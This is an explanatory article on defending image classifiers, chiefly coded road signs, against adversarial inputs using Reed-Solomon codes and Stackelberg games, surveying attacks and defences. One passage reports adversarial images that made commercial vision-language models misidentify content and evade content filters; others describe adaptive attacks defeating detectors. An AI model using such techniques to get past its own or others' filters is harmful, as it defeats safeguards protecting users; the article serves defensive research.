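# Error-correcting codes and game theory as a defence of classifiers against adversarial inputs

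## Adversarial inputs, error-correcting codes and games: the basic concepts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs of road signs into "stop", "yield" and "speed limit 50". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. They do well on ordinary photographs but badly on inputs designed to fool them. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier misclassify it as another sign, even though a human driver still recognises it.

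Most researchers working on this problem try to build a better classifier, but a designer can instead change the sign by adding a machine-readable pattern, perhaps visible only in infrared, that gives the sign's class in an error-correcting code. Such codes add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if part of it is corrupted; QR codes use them to stay readable despite dirt and scratches. In *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019) treat the sign as a transmitter and the car as a receiver. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, to work out when the car should report that someone may have tampered with the sign.

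### Adversarial inputs and the failure of early defences

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers usually call it an "adversarial example", a term that Ian Goodfellow coined. Early papers used the term for changes too small for a person to notice, but Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that the definition should not require the change to be small. The broader definition suits coded signs because people cannot read their infrared patterns, so an attacker has no reason to make subtle changes.

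Two groups published the basic attack on neural networks in 2013. A network's output is a differentiable function of the pixel values, so an attacker who has the network can compute its gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in those directions, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the network's answer changes.

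Researchers soon proposed defences, and many stopped the attacks their designers had tried. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. One trains the network with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, this detector caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the protected network, and it succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance over the pixels, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On small colour photographs, the detector did poorly even against attacks that did not target it, catching 70% of them only at a setting that also flagged 40% of unaltered images. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, defeated all ten methods.

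A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance with a filter that has no usable derivative or with random changes to the image. This makes the network's weaknesses harder to find but does not remove them. If a filter barely changes the picture, the attacker can run it as usual but leave it out when computing the gradient, which is then slightly wrong but still good enough. With methods like this they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The approach that held up best was adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial inputs. One such network kept 47% accuracy under attack on the colour photographs, for a fixed limit on how far each pixel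 could move.

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists. Goodfellow explains the same difficulty by who moves first. A defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, but defence is extremely hard when the attacker can react to it. Roadside equipment faces the harder case because it is installed before the attacker acts.

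The situation has not changed much since. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports adaptive attacks that get past leading defences of a newer type, which adjust a classifier's output after the network has computed it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had no access to the models' internals, so they computed the image alterations on public models, using basic techniques more than a decade old. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models in tests of mistaken identity and content-filter evasion.

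An error-correcting code offers a guarantee that depends on how many symbols the attacker changes, not on how clever the attack is.

### Codewords, distance and errors

A road system with only two signs, "stop" and "yield", could encode each sign's class in one bit, 0 for stop and 1 for yield, but then one flipped bit would turn a stop sign into a yield sign. The three-bit repetition code writes each bit three times, so stop becomes 000 and yield becomes 111. These two strings are its codewords. In general, a codeword is a string of n symbols that the code assigns to a message, which here is the sign's class.

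The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. The minimum distance of a code, written d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. For the repetition code, d is 3.

The reader picks the codeword closest to the string it receives. If dirt or an attacker flips one bit of a stop sign's codeword, the reader receives 010, which is closer to 000 than to 111, and correctly outputs "stop". If an attacker flips two bits, the reader receives 011 and outputs "yield". This is a decoding error, in which the received string is closer to the wrong codeword than to the right one. If the attacker flips all three bits, the reader receives 111, which is itself a valid codeword. Replacing a codeword completely with another valid one is called a substitution attack, and the reader cannot detect it from the received string.

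Two theorems in the textbook section *Error-correcting codes* give the general rule. A code can detect every pattern of up to d − 1 errors and correct every pattern of up to t errors, where t is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. The number t is called the correction radius, and the road-sign papers write it as d_o. A reader cannot have both benefits in full, because one that corrects errors would change 011 to 111 and accept the result, while one that only checks for damage would notice that 011 is not a codeword.

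Real systems need codes for more than two messages. The notation [n, k, d]_q describes a linear code that has minimum distance d and turns k message symbols into n symbols, each from an alphabet of q values. In a linear code, adding two codewords (by the arithmetic of the alphabet) always gives another codeword. The repetition code is [3, 1, 3]_2.

Sayin and colleagues use [7, 3, 5]_8, a Reed-Solomon code. Each symbol has eight possible values and so takes 3 bits. A message has k = 3 symbols, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different signs. The encoder treats these symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at seven points to produce a codeword of n = 7 symbols, or 21 bits. Any two codewords differ in at least d = 5 positions, so the decoder can always correct up to 2 symbol errors. No linear code with the same length and number of messages has a larger minimum distance, because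 d cannot exceed n − k + 1 (the Singleton bound), which Reed-Solomon codes reach.

The code corrects whole symbols rather than individual bits, so a sticker over one symbol causes one error whether it changes one of the symbol's three bits or all of them. The reader can still recover the sign if two such stickers spoil six bits, but three single-bit changes, each in a different symbol, exceed what the code is guaranteed to correct. Sayin and colleagues think symbols are the right unit for signs because graffiti, leaves and fading colours tend to damage neighbouring bits together.

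Damage beyond the correction radius can also cause a decoding failure, in which the received string lies within the correction radius of no codeword and the reader cannot decode it. The three-bit code never fails this way, because each of the eight possible strings is within one flip of 000 or 111. The seven-symbol code usually fails on heavily damaged strings. It has 8^7, or about 2.1 million, possible strings, and each of its 512 codewords has 1,079 strings within two symbol changes of it, including the codeword itself. These make up about 26% of all strings, so a vandal who scrambles the whole pattern at random will cause a decoding failure roughly three times in four. The car can then detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the sign.

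### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

Suppose the car decodes a sign after correcting one symbol. Either mud or an attacker could have caused the error. Reporting every such sign would waste road crews' time on muddy signs, but reporting none would let attackers experiment undetected. The defender's alert rule gives the car's probability of raising an alert for each number of corrected symbol errors. For the seven-symbol code, the rule consists of three probabilities, for zero, one and two corrected errors.

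Choosing these probabilities well requires anticipating the attacker's response. A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The small example below uses invented numbers. The car has just corrected one error and must either accept the sign or raise an alert. The attacker has either tampered with the sign or left it alone. The entries are the defender's losses.

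| | Attacker tampers | Attacker leaves the sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| Car accepts the sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car raises an alert | 0 | 3 |

We first assume that the game is zero-sum, so one player's loss is the other's gain. The attacker therefore gains even from a false alarm. If the car always accepts, the attacker tampers and the defender loses 6, whereas if it always alerts, the attacker does not tamper and the defender loses 3 from the false alarm.

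The defender does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the car alerts with probability 2/3, the average loss is 6 × 1/3 = 2 when the attacker tampers and 3 × 2/3 = 2 when the attacker does nothing, so the attacker cannot push it above 2. The attacker's best mixed strategy is to tamper with probability 1/3, and the defender's average loss is then 2 whether it accepts or alerts. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

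A Nash equilibrium describes players who choose without seeing each other's choice. A car maker has to assume that attackers know its defence, since they can buy the car and study it. This situation is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, responds knowing that strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that gives it the best outcome when the follower responds with its own best reply. If the strategy is random, the follower knows the probability of an alert but not the outcome of the next random draw.

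In the zero-sum game above, the defender does no worse by moving first. An attacker who knows that the car alerts with probability 2/3 still cannot get more than 2. This follows from the minimax theorem, which holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions if the players can use mixed strategies.

Outside zero-sum games, the order of moves can change the result. Suppose the defender's losses stay the same, but the attacker gains 6 from undetected tampering, loses 6 when caught, and gets nothing from a false alarm. In the Nash equilibrium, the car alerts half the time, the attacker tampers one time in three, and the defender's expected loss is still 2. If the defender instead commits publicly to an alert probability slightly above one half, the attacker expects to lose by tampering and leaves the sign alone. The defender's expected loss then drops to about 1.5, all from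 false alarms.

Which version fits depends on what the attacker wants. Goodfellow warns against assuming that every attacker wants the exact opposite of what the defender wants. For example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock must be mistaken for a person who has access, and gains nothing from other mistakes. Sayin and colleagues model their road sign as a zero-sum Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. The attacker knows the alert rule before picking a sign and the string to put on it, so the model includes the adaptive attacker of 2017 and 2018 from the start. With hundreds of signs, the attacker has too many options to list, so Sayin and colleagues also introduce a "relaxed" attacker, a fictitious one that has more options than any real attacker but makes the game small enough to solve.

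### Where the code sits, and who controls the input

The codes discussed so far are applied to the input, so the attacker has to alter the codeword itself. The minimum distance directly determines how many marks the attacker must change.

A designer who cannot alter the objects in front of the camera can still put a code inside the network, by encoding the picture after it is taken or by adding redundancy to the values that one layer passes to the next. But an attacker who puts stickers on a sign acts before the encoding, so the encoder produces a valid codeword for the altered picture, and there are no errors to correct. Minimum distance on its own protects only against changes made after the encoding, so the defence also needs something else, such as a secret key that the attacker lacks.

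The code can also be applied to the output labels. An ordinary ten-class classifier has ten outputs and chooses the class with the largest one. With error-correcting output codes (ECOC), the designer gives each class a codeword of, for example, 15 bits, trains the network to produce those bits, and chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to the output. If the minimum distance between codewords is 7, this corrects up to three wrong bits. But an attacker changes pixels, and because all 15 bits depend on the same image, one small change may flip many of them together. The distance between codewords therefore has no fixed relation to the effort an attacker needs to alter the image successfully.

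The direct guarantee therefore applies only to codes on the input, and only when the designer can decide what the input looks like before an attacker acts. Road signs meet this condition because a public authority designs and installs them. Sayin and colleagues also suggest warehouse inventory and robotic sorting, where a firm can print marks on its own shelves and parcels. Nobody can require pedestrians to wear codewords, so a car has to recognise them from the picture alone, using a classifier that coded signs do not protect.

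Even with signs, this control is incomplete. An attacker can paint over the pattern or put up a fake sign without one. A car that finds no readable code must then either rely on the sign's image or treat the sign as suspect. Sayin and colleagues propose combining the coded pattern with ordinary image recognition, so the car keeps the old classifier and its weaknesses.

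## What minimum distance proves about an attacker

Error-correcting codes were first developed to correct accidental errors. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, started from two relay computers built by Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day. An attacker can plan errors to do the most damage, but Hamming's geometric argument still applies because it depends only on the number of errors, not their cause.

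### The distance theorem

The proof uses the triangle inequality: the Hamming distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. This holds because wherever x and z have different symbols, y must differ from at least one of them, so that position adds at least one to the sum.

Suppose a sign carries the codeword c, and an attacker changes at most t of its symbols, which produces the received string r. Let c′ be any other codeword. The triangle inequality gives

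distance(c, c′) ≤ distance(c, r) + distance(r, c′).

The left side is at least d, and the distance from c to r is at most t, so r is at least d − t symbols from c′. Because t is (d − 1)/2 rounded down, d − t is at least t + 1. The received string is therefore closer to c than to any other codeword, so the reader recovers the right class.

Every other codeword differs from c in at least d symbols, so an attacker who changes between 1 and d − 1 symbols of c cannot produce a codeword. A reader that only checks whether it has received a codeword will therefore detect the change.

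Neither argument depends on what the attacker knows or can compute, so adaptive attacks have nothing to exploit within this limit.

The limit is also exact, as the textbook section *Error-correcting codes* proves by building a string between two codewords at the minimum distance. If the two codewords, c and c′, differ in five symbols, an attacker can copy three of those five from c′ into c. The new string is three changes from c but only two from c′, so the reader outputs c′. A better decoder would not help, because a genuine c′ sign with two damaged symbols can look exactly the same.

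### Correction and detection share one distance

Correcting errors makes the attacker's task easier, because the altered string only has to be close to a wrong codeword, not match it exactly. McEliece and Swanson (1985) state in *On the Decoder Error Probability for Reed-Solomon Codes* that if a code has minimum distance d, a decoder that corrects up to s errors cannot make a decoding error until at least d − s symbols have changed.

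The designer may set s below the maximum. According to Hamming, a code with minimum distance 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four. The table shows these options for the seven-symbol road-sign code, [7, 3, 5]_8. Its last column is for the case where there is no attacker and the camera misreads each symbol independently with probability 5%.

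| Errors the reader corrects | Fewest changes that can cause a decoding error | Random strings accepted as some sign | Readings that lose the true sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 26.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.02% | 30.2% |

A car that corrected no errors would be the hardest to mislead, but under this noise it would lose three in ten readings of untouched signs. Sayin and colleagues choose full correction, which makes attacks harder to detect, and partly make up for this by letting the car raise an alert about a sign it has corrected.

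### The price of distance

A larger minimum distance makes the attacker's job harder, but the designer must accept fewer classes or a longer pattern to get it. The Singleton bound, d ≤ n − k + 1, describes this trade-off, and McEliece and Swanson prove it in a few lines. A code with k message symbols has q^k codewords, but k − 1 positions can hold only q^(k−1) different combinations. At least two codewords must therefore agree in all k − 1 positions, so they can differ only in the remaining n − k + 1. In the road-sign code, two positions allow 64 combinations for 512 codewords, so some codewords share both symbols and differ in at most five positions.

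In a Reed-Solomon code with k = 3, each message is a polynomial of degree at most two, and its codeword lists the polynomial's values at seven points. Two different polynomials of this kind have the same value at no more than two points, so their codewords differ in at least five positions, and the code reaches the bound.

For patterns of seven symbols with eight possible values each, the designer can choose among these codes:

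| Code | Different signs | Minimum distance | Errors always corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 5, 3]_8 | 32,768 | 3 | 1 |
| [7, 4, 4]_8 | 4,096 | 4 | 1 |
| [7, 3, 5]_8 | 512 | 5 | 2 |
| [7, 2, 6]_8 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| [7, 1, 7]_8 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Each extra unit of distance divides the number of signs by eight. Sayin and colleagues compare [7, 5, 3]_8 with [7, 3, 5]_8, which both occupy 21 bits. At a symbol error rate of 10% and with no attack, the code with 32,768 signs loses the true sign in 15.0% of readings, and the code with 512 signs in 2.6%. With the smaller set of signs, an attacker needs three changes instead of two to cause a decoding error, and five instead of three for a clean substitution. Extra signs are useful if the pattern has to carry more than the sign's class, such as details of the road ahead. An authority that needed only 64 signs could do better with [7, 2, 6]_8, where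 an attacker needs at least four changes to cause a decoding error.

The designer can also increase the distance by using a longer code. Sayin and colleagues' longest example with three message symbols, [15, 3, 13]_16, distinguishes 4,096 signs and corrects six symbol errors, but it takes 60 bits. On a sign of the same size, each symbol then has less than half the area, and a sticker that used to cover one symbol may cover two. The number of correctable errors triples from two to six, but if the symbols divide the pattern's area equally, the correctable share rises only from two sevenths (29%) to six fifteenths (40%). The gain may be smaller in practice, because Sayin and colleagues compare the codes at equal symbol error rates, while a camera may misread smaller marks more often. No code can guarantee correction once half its symbols have changed, since d cannot exceed n.

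### Chosen errors in the seven-symbol code

How much an attacker can do beyond the correction radius depends on where the other codewords lie. In a linear code, every codeword has the same number of other codewords at each distance, so we only need to count them from one codeword.

A codeword at distance 5 from the sign's codeword agrees with it in two positions, which can be chosen in 21 ways. The difference between the two polynomials must be zero at both points, which determines it except for a multiplier with seven possible values, so there are 21 × 7 = 147 such codewords. At any one position, 63 of the 511 other codewords agree with the sign's codeword. Of these, 42 also agree in a second position, which leaves 21 that agree only there. Over seven positions, that makes 21 × 7 = 147 codewords at distance 6. The remaining 217 differ in all seven symbols.

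An attacker who wants to make a substitution that leaves no errors for the reader to correct must therefore change at least five symbols. If the attacker lets the reader correct two errors, three changes are enough to make the reader decode to any of the 147 nearest codewords. The attacker can find these codewords without a search by picking two positions to leave unchanged and writing down the polynomial directly.

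The number of changes an attacker needs also depends on the target sign. Three changes can turn a given sign into any of 147 of the 511 others, but turning it into a sign at distance 7 takes at least five. The designer assigns the codewords and could give the signs that are most dangerous to confuse, such as "stop" and a high speed limit, codewords that are as far apart as possible. Up to eight signs can all lie at distance 7 from one another. Minimum distance alone does not show this, because it describes only the closest pair.

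Random damage is much less effective than these chosen changes. The next table counts every string that an attacker or vandal could produce by changing a given number of symbols on one sign.

| Symbols changed | Possible strings | Strings that cause a decoding error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1,078 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 12,005 | 1,470 | 12.2% |
| 4 | 84,035 | 20,580 | 24.5% |
| 5 | 352,947 | 99,666 | 28.2% |
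| 6 | 823,543 | 210,994 | 25.6% |
| 7 | 823,543 | 218,659 | 26.6% |

Someone who sprays paint over three symbols, leaving them with random values, misleads the car about one time in eight, and the rest of the time decoding fails. An attacker who knows the code can pick one of the 1,470 strings and mislead the car every time, as long as the camera adds no further errors.

The shares settle near 26% because heavily damaged strings resemble random ones, and the reader can decode 26% of all possible strings. *The undetected error probability for Reed-Solomon codes*, by Cheung and McEliece, derives an exact formula for the share after any number of random errors and finds that it quickly approaches the value for random strings.

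In long codes, chosen errors can be far more likely than random ones to cause a decoding error. The Voyager spacecraft used a Reed-Solomon code with 255 symbols, 223 of them for the message, which corrects up to 16 symbol errors. McEliece and Swanson calculated that if exactly 17 random symbols go wrong, the chance of a decoding error is about 1.1 × 10^−14. Their result assumes that all patterns with the same number of errors are equally likely, which is reasonable for radio noise in deep space. But an attacker who could choose the 17 errors would pick a codeword at distance 33 from the one sent, copy 17 of the symbols where the two differ, and cause a decoding error with certainty. A tiny probability of undetected error is therefore no evidence of security against an attacker, which depends on how many symbols the attacker must change, in this case 17.

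Some decoders take advantage of randomness in the errors. *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (2025) studies mixtures of adversarial and random errors. For interleaved Reed-Solomon codes, which bundle several codewords together, it shows that a fast decoder achieves the information-theoretic optimum for most mixtures. If the attacker chooses all the errors, however, the guarantee still extends only to half the minimum distance.

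Ordinary classifiers also tolerate random changes better than chosen ones, but the difference appears even when the changes are small. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) attribute this to compression, because a classifier reduces a long input to a few numbers before it decides. They first model the compression as a random linear map from N numbers to M numbers. With high probability, the attacker needs a change only about √(M/N) times as large as the random noise that the classifier tolerates. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ten outputs, the formula gives roughly one ninth, though this is only an illustration because the theorem requires a large M. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear map may not describe practical systems.

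A decoder compares the whole received string with the codewords, so errors chosen by an attacker do no more harm than random ones, provided they stay within the correction radius. Photographs and speech have no such codewords. Xie and colleagues point out that engineers control the encoder of a communication system, but physical laws determine how a spoken sentence becomes sound. The same sentence can also be spoken in countless valid ways, with different accents, pitches and loudness, while coded signs have exactly one codeword per class.

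### How noise and stickers use up the correction radius

The theorem's limit applies to the total number of errors, whether accidental or deliberate. If mud has spoiled one symbol of a sign and an attacker changes another, the seven-symbol code cannot correct any more errors. Whatever wrong value the mud has given the symbol, 15 of the codewords at distance 5 from the correct one have that value in the same position, so an attacker can cause a decoding error by changing two more symbols to match one of those codewords.

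Camera noise has a similar effect, except that the attacker cannot see it in advance. Sayin and colleagues assume that each symbol goes wrong independently with probability p_e and is then equally likely to become any of the other seven values. Under that model, a reader using [7, 3, 5]_8 loses the true sign this often:

| Symbol error rate p_e | No symbols altered | One symbol altered | Two symbols altered |
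|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.01% | 0.15% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 40.0% |

An attacker who alters two symbols stays within the correction radius, but at 10% noise the car fails to recover the sign in four readings out of ten. Most of these losses are decoding failures, which the car can detect, and the rest are decoding errors. Still, a designer who expects one noise error per sign should count on correcting only one change chosen by the attacker. Assuming independent errors probably overstates the code's reliability, because a shadow or a patch of dirt often spoils several symbols at once.

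We count errors in symbols rather than bits because damage can affect neighbouring bits together. For comparison, the extended Golay code, a standard 24-bit binary code, can be shortened to 21 bits and 512 codewords with a minimum distance of 8 bits. It then takes the same space and encodes the same number of signs as the Reed-Solomon code [7, 3, 5]_8. The shortened Golay code corrects any three single-bit errors, which the Reed-Solomon code cannot always do. But it gives no guarantee against two stickers that each spoil a whole symbol, which the Reed-Solomon code always corrects.

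Sayin and colleagues argue that changing isolated bits would require great precision, since each bit occupies so little of the sign. This is a good argument for weather and graffiti, but a weaker one for an attacker with a printed stencil, who can make small marks in exactly the right places. Making the car read a particular wrong sign is still harder, because each altered symbol must take one specific value, and flipping one bit can produce only three of the seven wrong values.

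The reader can tolerate more damaged symbols if it can detect which ones are damaged. Any three symbols determine the codeword of [7, 3, 5]_8, because three points determine a polynomial of degree at most two. If a sticker visibly blanks out four of the seven symbols, the reader can still recover the sign from the other three. Such known gaps are called erasures in coding theory, and each uses up half as much distance as an error. Sayin and colleagues' noise model has no erasures, since every damaged symbol turns into another valid value. A reader that used erasures would handle crude stickers better, but an attacker could prevent this by printing plausible symbols instead of blanks.

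### Attacks outside the theorem

Hamming distance counts the symbols changed in a string, not how noticeable the changes are to a person. Three altered symbols could be three large patches of paint or three marks visible only in infrared, and the theorem treats both cases alike. The number of changes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because someone who has already printed one false symbol may find it easy to print seven.

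The theorem also covers only what happens after the camera has found the pattern, aligned it and converted it into symbols. If an attacker disturbs one of those steps, for example by hiding a corner that the software uses for alignment, one small mark might corrupt all seven symbols. The minimum distance would then no longer set a lower limit on the attacker's effort.

A code's minimum distance, d, cannot stop a substitution attack by someone willing to change d or more symbols. Codes that protect a neural network's stored numbers have the same weakness. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes flipping stored bits until the decoder reads a different valid codeword, which reverses the sign of the number. A larger d forces the attacker to make more changes but cannot rule out the attack, because the encoding rule is public and anyone can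 compute a valid codeword. Preventing it requires something the attacker cannot compute, such as a digital signature.

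## Earlier game models: sender against jammer, classifier against attacker

The road-sign game combines two older lines of research. Information theorists studied how to get a message past a jammer, and machine-learning researchers studied how to classify data that an attacker has altered.

### Sending a message past a jammer

In *The Capacities of Certain Channel Classes Under Random Coding* (1960), Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian let a jammer control the channel between a sender and a receiver. For each symbol sent, the jammer picks the channel's state, which affects how the symbol is distorted. The jammer knows how the code works but does not see the message. This model is now called the arbitrarily varying channel. Its capacity is the highest rate, in bits per symbol, at which long codes can deliver messages with as few errors as desired, whatever states the jammer picks.

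Suppose the sender transmits 0 or 1, the jammer adds 0 or 1, and the receiver sees only the sum. If the code is fixed and public, the jammer can transmit a codeword of its own. The receiver then sees the sum of two codewords and cannot tell which one came from the sender. A longer code does not help, so the capacity is zero.

Now suppose the sender and receiver share a secret random number that selects one code from a large collection. The jammer no longer knows which codewords are in use, and the worst it can do is add 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The receiver can tell the sender's bit from a sum of 0 or 2 but learns nothing about it from a sum of 1. Each case occurs half the time, so the capacity rises from zero to half a bit per symbol.

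Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian proved the general formula for codes chosen with shared randomness:

C = max over P of min over Q of I(X; Y).

P is the sender's distribution over symbols and Q is the jammer's distribution over states. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that a received symbol Y reveals about the sent symbol X. Because I(X; Y) is concave in P and convex in Q, maximising over P and minimising over Q gives the same value in either order, so neither side gains by moving second.

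The sender and receiver must share the randomness. If only the sender randomises, the jammer can run the same random encoder on a message of its own, and the receiver still cannot tell which message is the sender's. Ahlswede proved in 1978 that, if errors are averaged over all messages, the capacity without shared randomness is either zero or the same as with it. Sharing randomness therefore raises the capacity only where the jammer could otherwise block communication completely, as in the example.

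A secret would also help protect a coded road sign. Suppose the authority replaces each symbol c of the seven-symbol code with m·c + a, where m is never zero. The values of m and a are chosen at random for each symbol and shared only with the cars. An attacker can still alter three symbols, but after the car unscrambles them, each altered symbol is equally likely to have any of its seven wrong values. The chance of a decoding error drops from certainty to 12.2%, the same as for random damage, and it never exceeds 28.2% however many symbols the attacker changes. However, every car needs the secret values, so an attacker could get them by buying a car.

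### Classifiers that anticipate an attacker

Spam filters face an opponent who rewrites messages to get through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an attacker who can change a message's features. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, while the attacker gains when spam gets through and loses with each change. The paper's main result is a method that starts with an ordinary classifier, computes the attacker's best changes against it, and then computes the classifier's best response to those changes. The attacker could respond again to the new classifier, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

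Brückner and Scheffer looked for equilibria in what they called prediction games. The learner chooses the weights of a classifier, such as a logistic regression, and is penalised for wrong predictions and large weights. The attacker chooses how to transform the data and is penalised for moving it far from the original. In the Nash version, both choose at the same time, and the main theorem gives conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium without randomisation. Roughly, the losses must be smooth and convex, and the penalties on large weights and large changes must be strong enough. In the Stackelberg version, the learner commits first, and Brückner and Scheffer turn the problem into a single optimisation by replacing the attacker's choice with the conditions that define its best reply.

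These games fix the general form of the classifier in advance. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, instead let the defender use any rule at all. The defender faces an agent who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution. The attacker chooses a behaviour v that earns a reward R(v), and the defender chooses at the same time which behaviours to flag. A flagged attacker keeps the reward but pays a detection cost c_d. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays c_fa for each false alarm. Per attacker, the defender's loss is

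R(v) − c_d (if flagged) + ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of ordinary users flagged).

Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fit spam, because a filtered message earns the spammer nothing. It fits an app store better, since a malicious app can make money before the store removes it.

### Why the defender mixes thresholds

In this invented example, an attacker uploads either a mild malicious app, which earns 1, or an aggressive one, which earns 3. The attacker loses 4 if the app is flagged. There are four honest apps for every malicious one, and one of those four looks aggressive. The store loses 2 for each false alarm. The table shows the store's loss per malicious app.

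| | Mild attack | Aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every app | 5 | 7 |
| Flag aggressive-looking apps | 3 | 1 |
| Flag no apps | 1 | 3 |

An attacker who knows which fixed rule the store uses can make the store lose at least 3. If the store instead tosses a fair coin for each app to choose between the last two rules, its average loss is 2 against either attack, so the randomised detector beats every fixed one. The table leaves out the rule of flagging only mild-looking apps, which does worse against both attacks than flagging none.

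All three rules in the table are thresholds on the attacker's reward, so the store flags every behaviour that would earn an attacker at least a certain amount. The main theorem of Dritsoula and colleagues is that the defender never needs any other kind of rule. With 20 possible behaviours, there are more than a million ways to choose which ones to flag, but only 21 of them are thresholds.

The proof has three steps. First, the defender's strategy affects the payoffs only through the probability of flagging each behaviour. Second, if ordinary users sometimes show each behaviour, the equilibrium probability of detection cannot fall as the reward rises. If a less rewarding behaviour were flagged more often than a more rewarding one, the attacker would avoid it, and flagging it would only cause false alarms. Third, a mixture of thresholds can produce any detection probabilities that never fall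 as the reward rises.

A second theorem gives the probability of each threshold in the mixture. It equals the step up in reward from the next lower level, divided by c_d, though the lowest threshold in use can be an exception. In the example this is (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2, which makes the extra risk of detection cancel the extra reward. The attacker mostly imitates ordinary users, choosing among the more rewarding behaviours in proportion to how often ordinary users show them.

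The store loses nothing by announcing in advance that it will choose its rule by coin toss. Its loss from false alarms does not depend on what the attacker does, so an attacker who maximises its own payoff also maximises the store's loss. The minimax theorem then applies, and the store loses 2 whether it moves first or at the same time as the attacker. It would lose 3 if it had to announce a fixed rule, or if the attacker could predict how the coin would land. The argument also assumes that the attacker loses exactly as much from detection as the defender gains, which Dritsoula and colleagues list among the main limits of their model.

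*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the best defence in a game with uncertainty is again to randomise over threshold classifiers.

The theorem does not apply to road signs. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretical Error-Correction Framework for Secure Traffic-Sign Classification*, point out that distance, viewing angle and other random effects alter the input after the attack. Suppose the attacker's reward falls with each symbol the attack has to change. A car that corrects one symbol cannot determine whether the attacker changed only that one, or changed two and the camera misread one of them back to its original value. The two attacks have different rewards but produce the same string, so the car cannot determine which reward to compare with the threshold. It could estimate the reward, but the estimate would depend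 on the attacker's strategy, which depends on the car's rule for raising an alert. Sayin and colleagues therefore base the alert on the number of symbols the car has corrected.

### When randomising helps a neural network

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They proved that their game has no Nash equilibrium if the attacker and the classifier both play fixed strategies, and argued that some randomised classifier outperforms any fixed one. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

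These numbers should be treated with caution, because *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that existing classifiers of this type, which pick one network at random for each input, are more vulnerable than their designers claimed. Random choice does have one proven advantage. Under attack, it is never worse than using the worst of the networks, whereas averaging their outputs can be worse than using any one of them alone.

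Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out when choosing a classifier at random lowers adversarial risk, the expected error when an attacker may move each input by up to a distance ε. It helps on inputs where the attacker can fool each of several classifiers but not all of them with the same change. In their extreme example, the data consist of a single point, and each classifier has a straight boundary at distance exactly ε from it. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the point to its boundary, so every fixed classifier has a risk of 1. But each boundary requires a different move, so if the defender picks the boundary's direction at random, the attacker almost surely guesses wrong and the risk falls to 0.

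A single curved boundary outside the circle would also reduce the risk to 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, when there are only two classes, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as the randomised one. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier assigns input x to class 1. Each number α between 0 and 1 defines a fixed classifier that assigns x to class 1 when h(x) is greater than α. The randomised classifier's adversarial risk is at least the average risk of these fixed classifiers over all α, so at least one of them does no worse.

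The app store also has only two classes, but it gains from randomising because its attacker earns more from some attacks than from others, whereas adversarial risk counts every misclassification equally. If both attacks earned the attacker the same amount, randomising would do no better than the store's best fixed rule.

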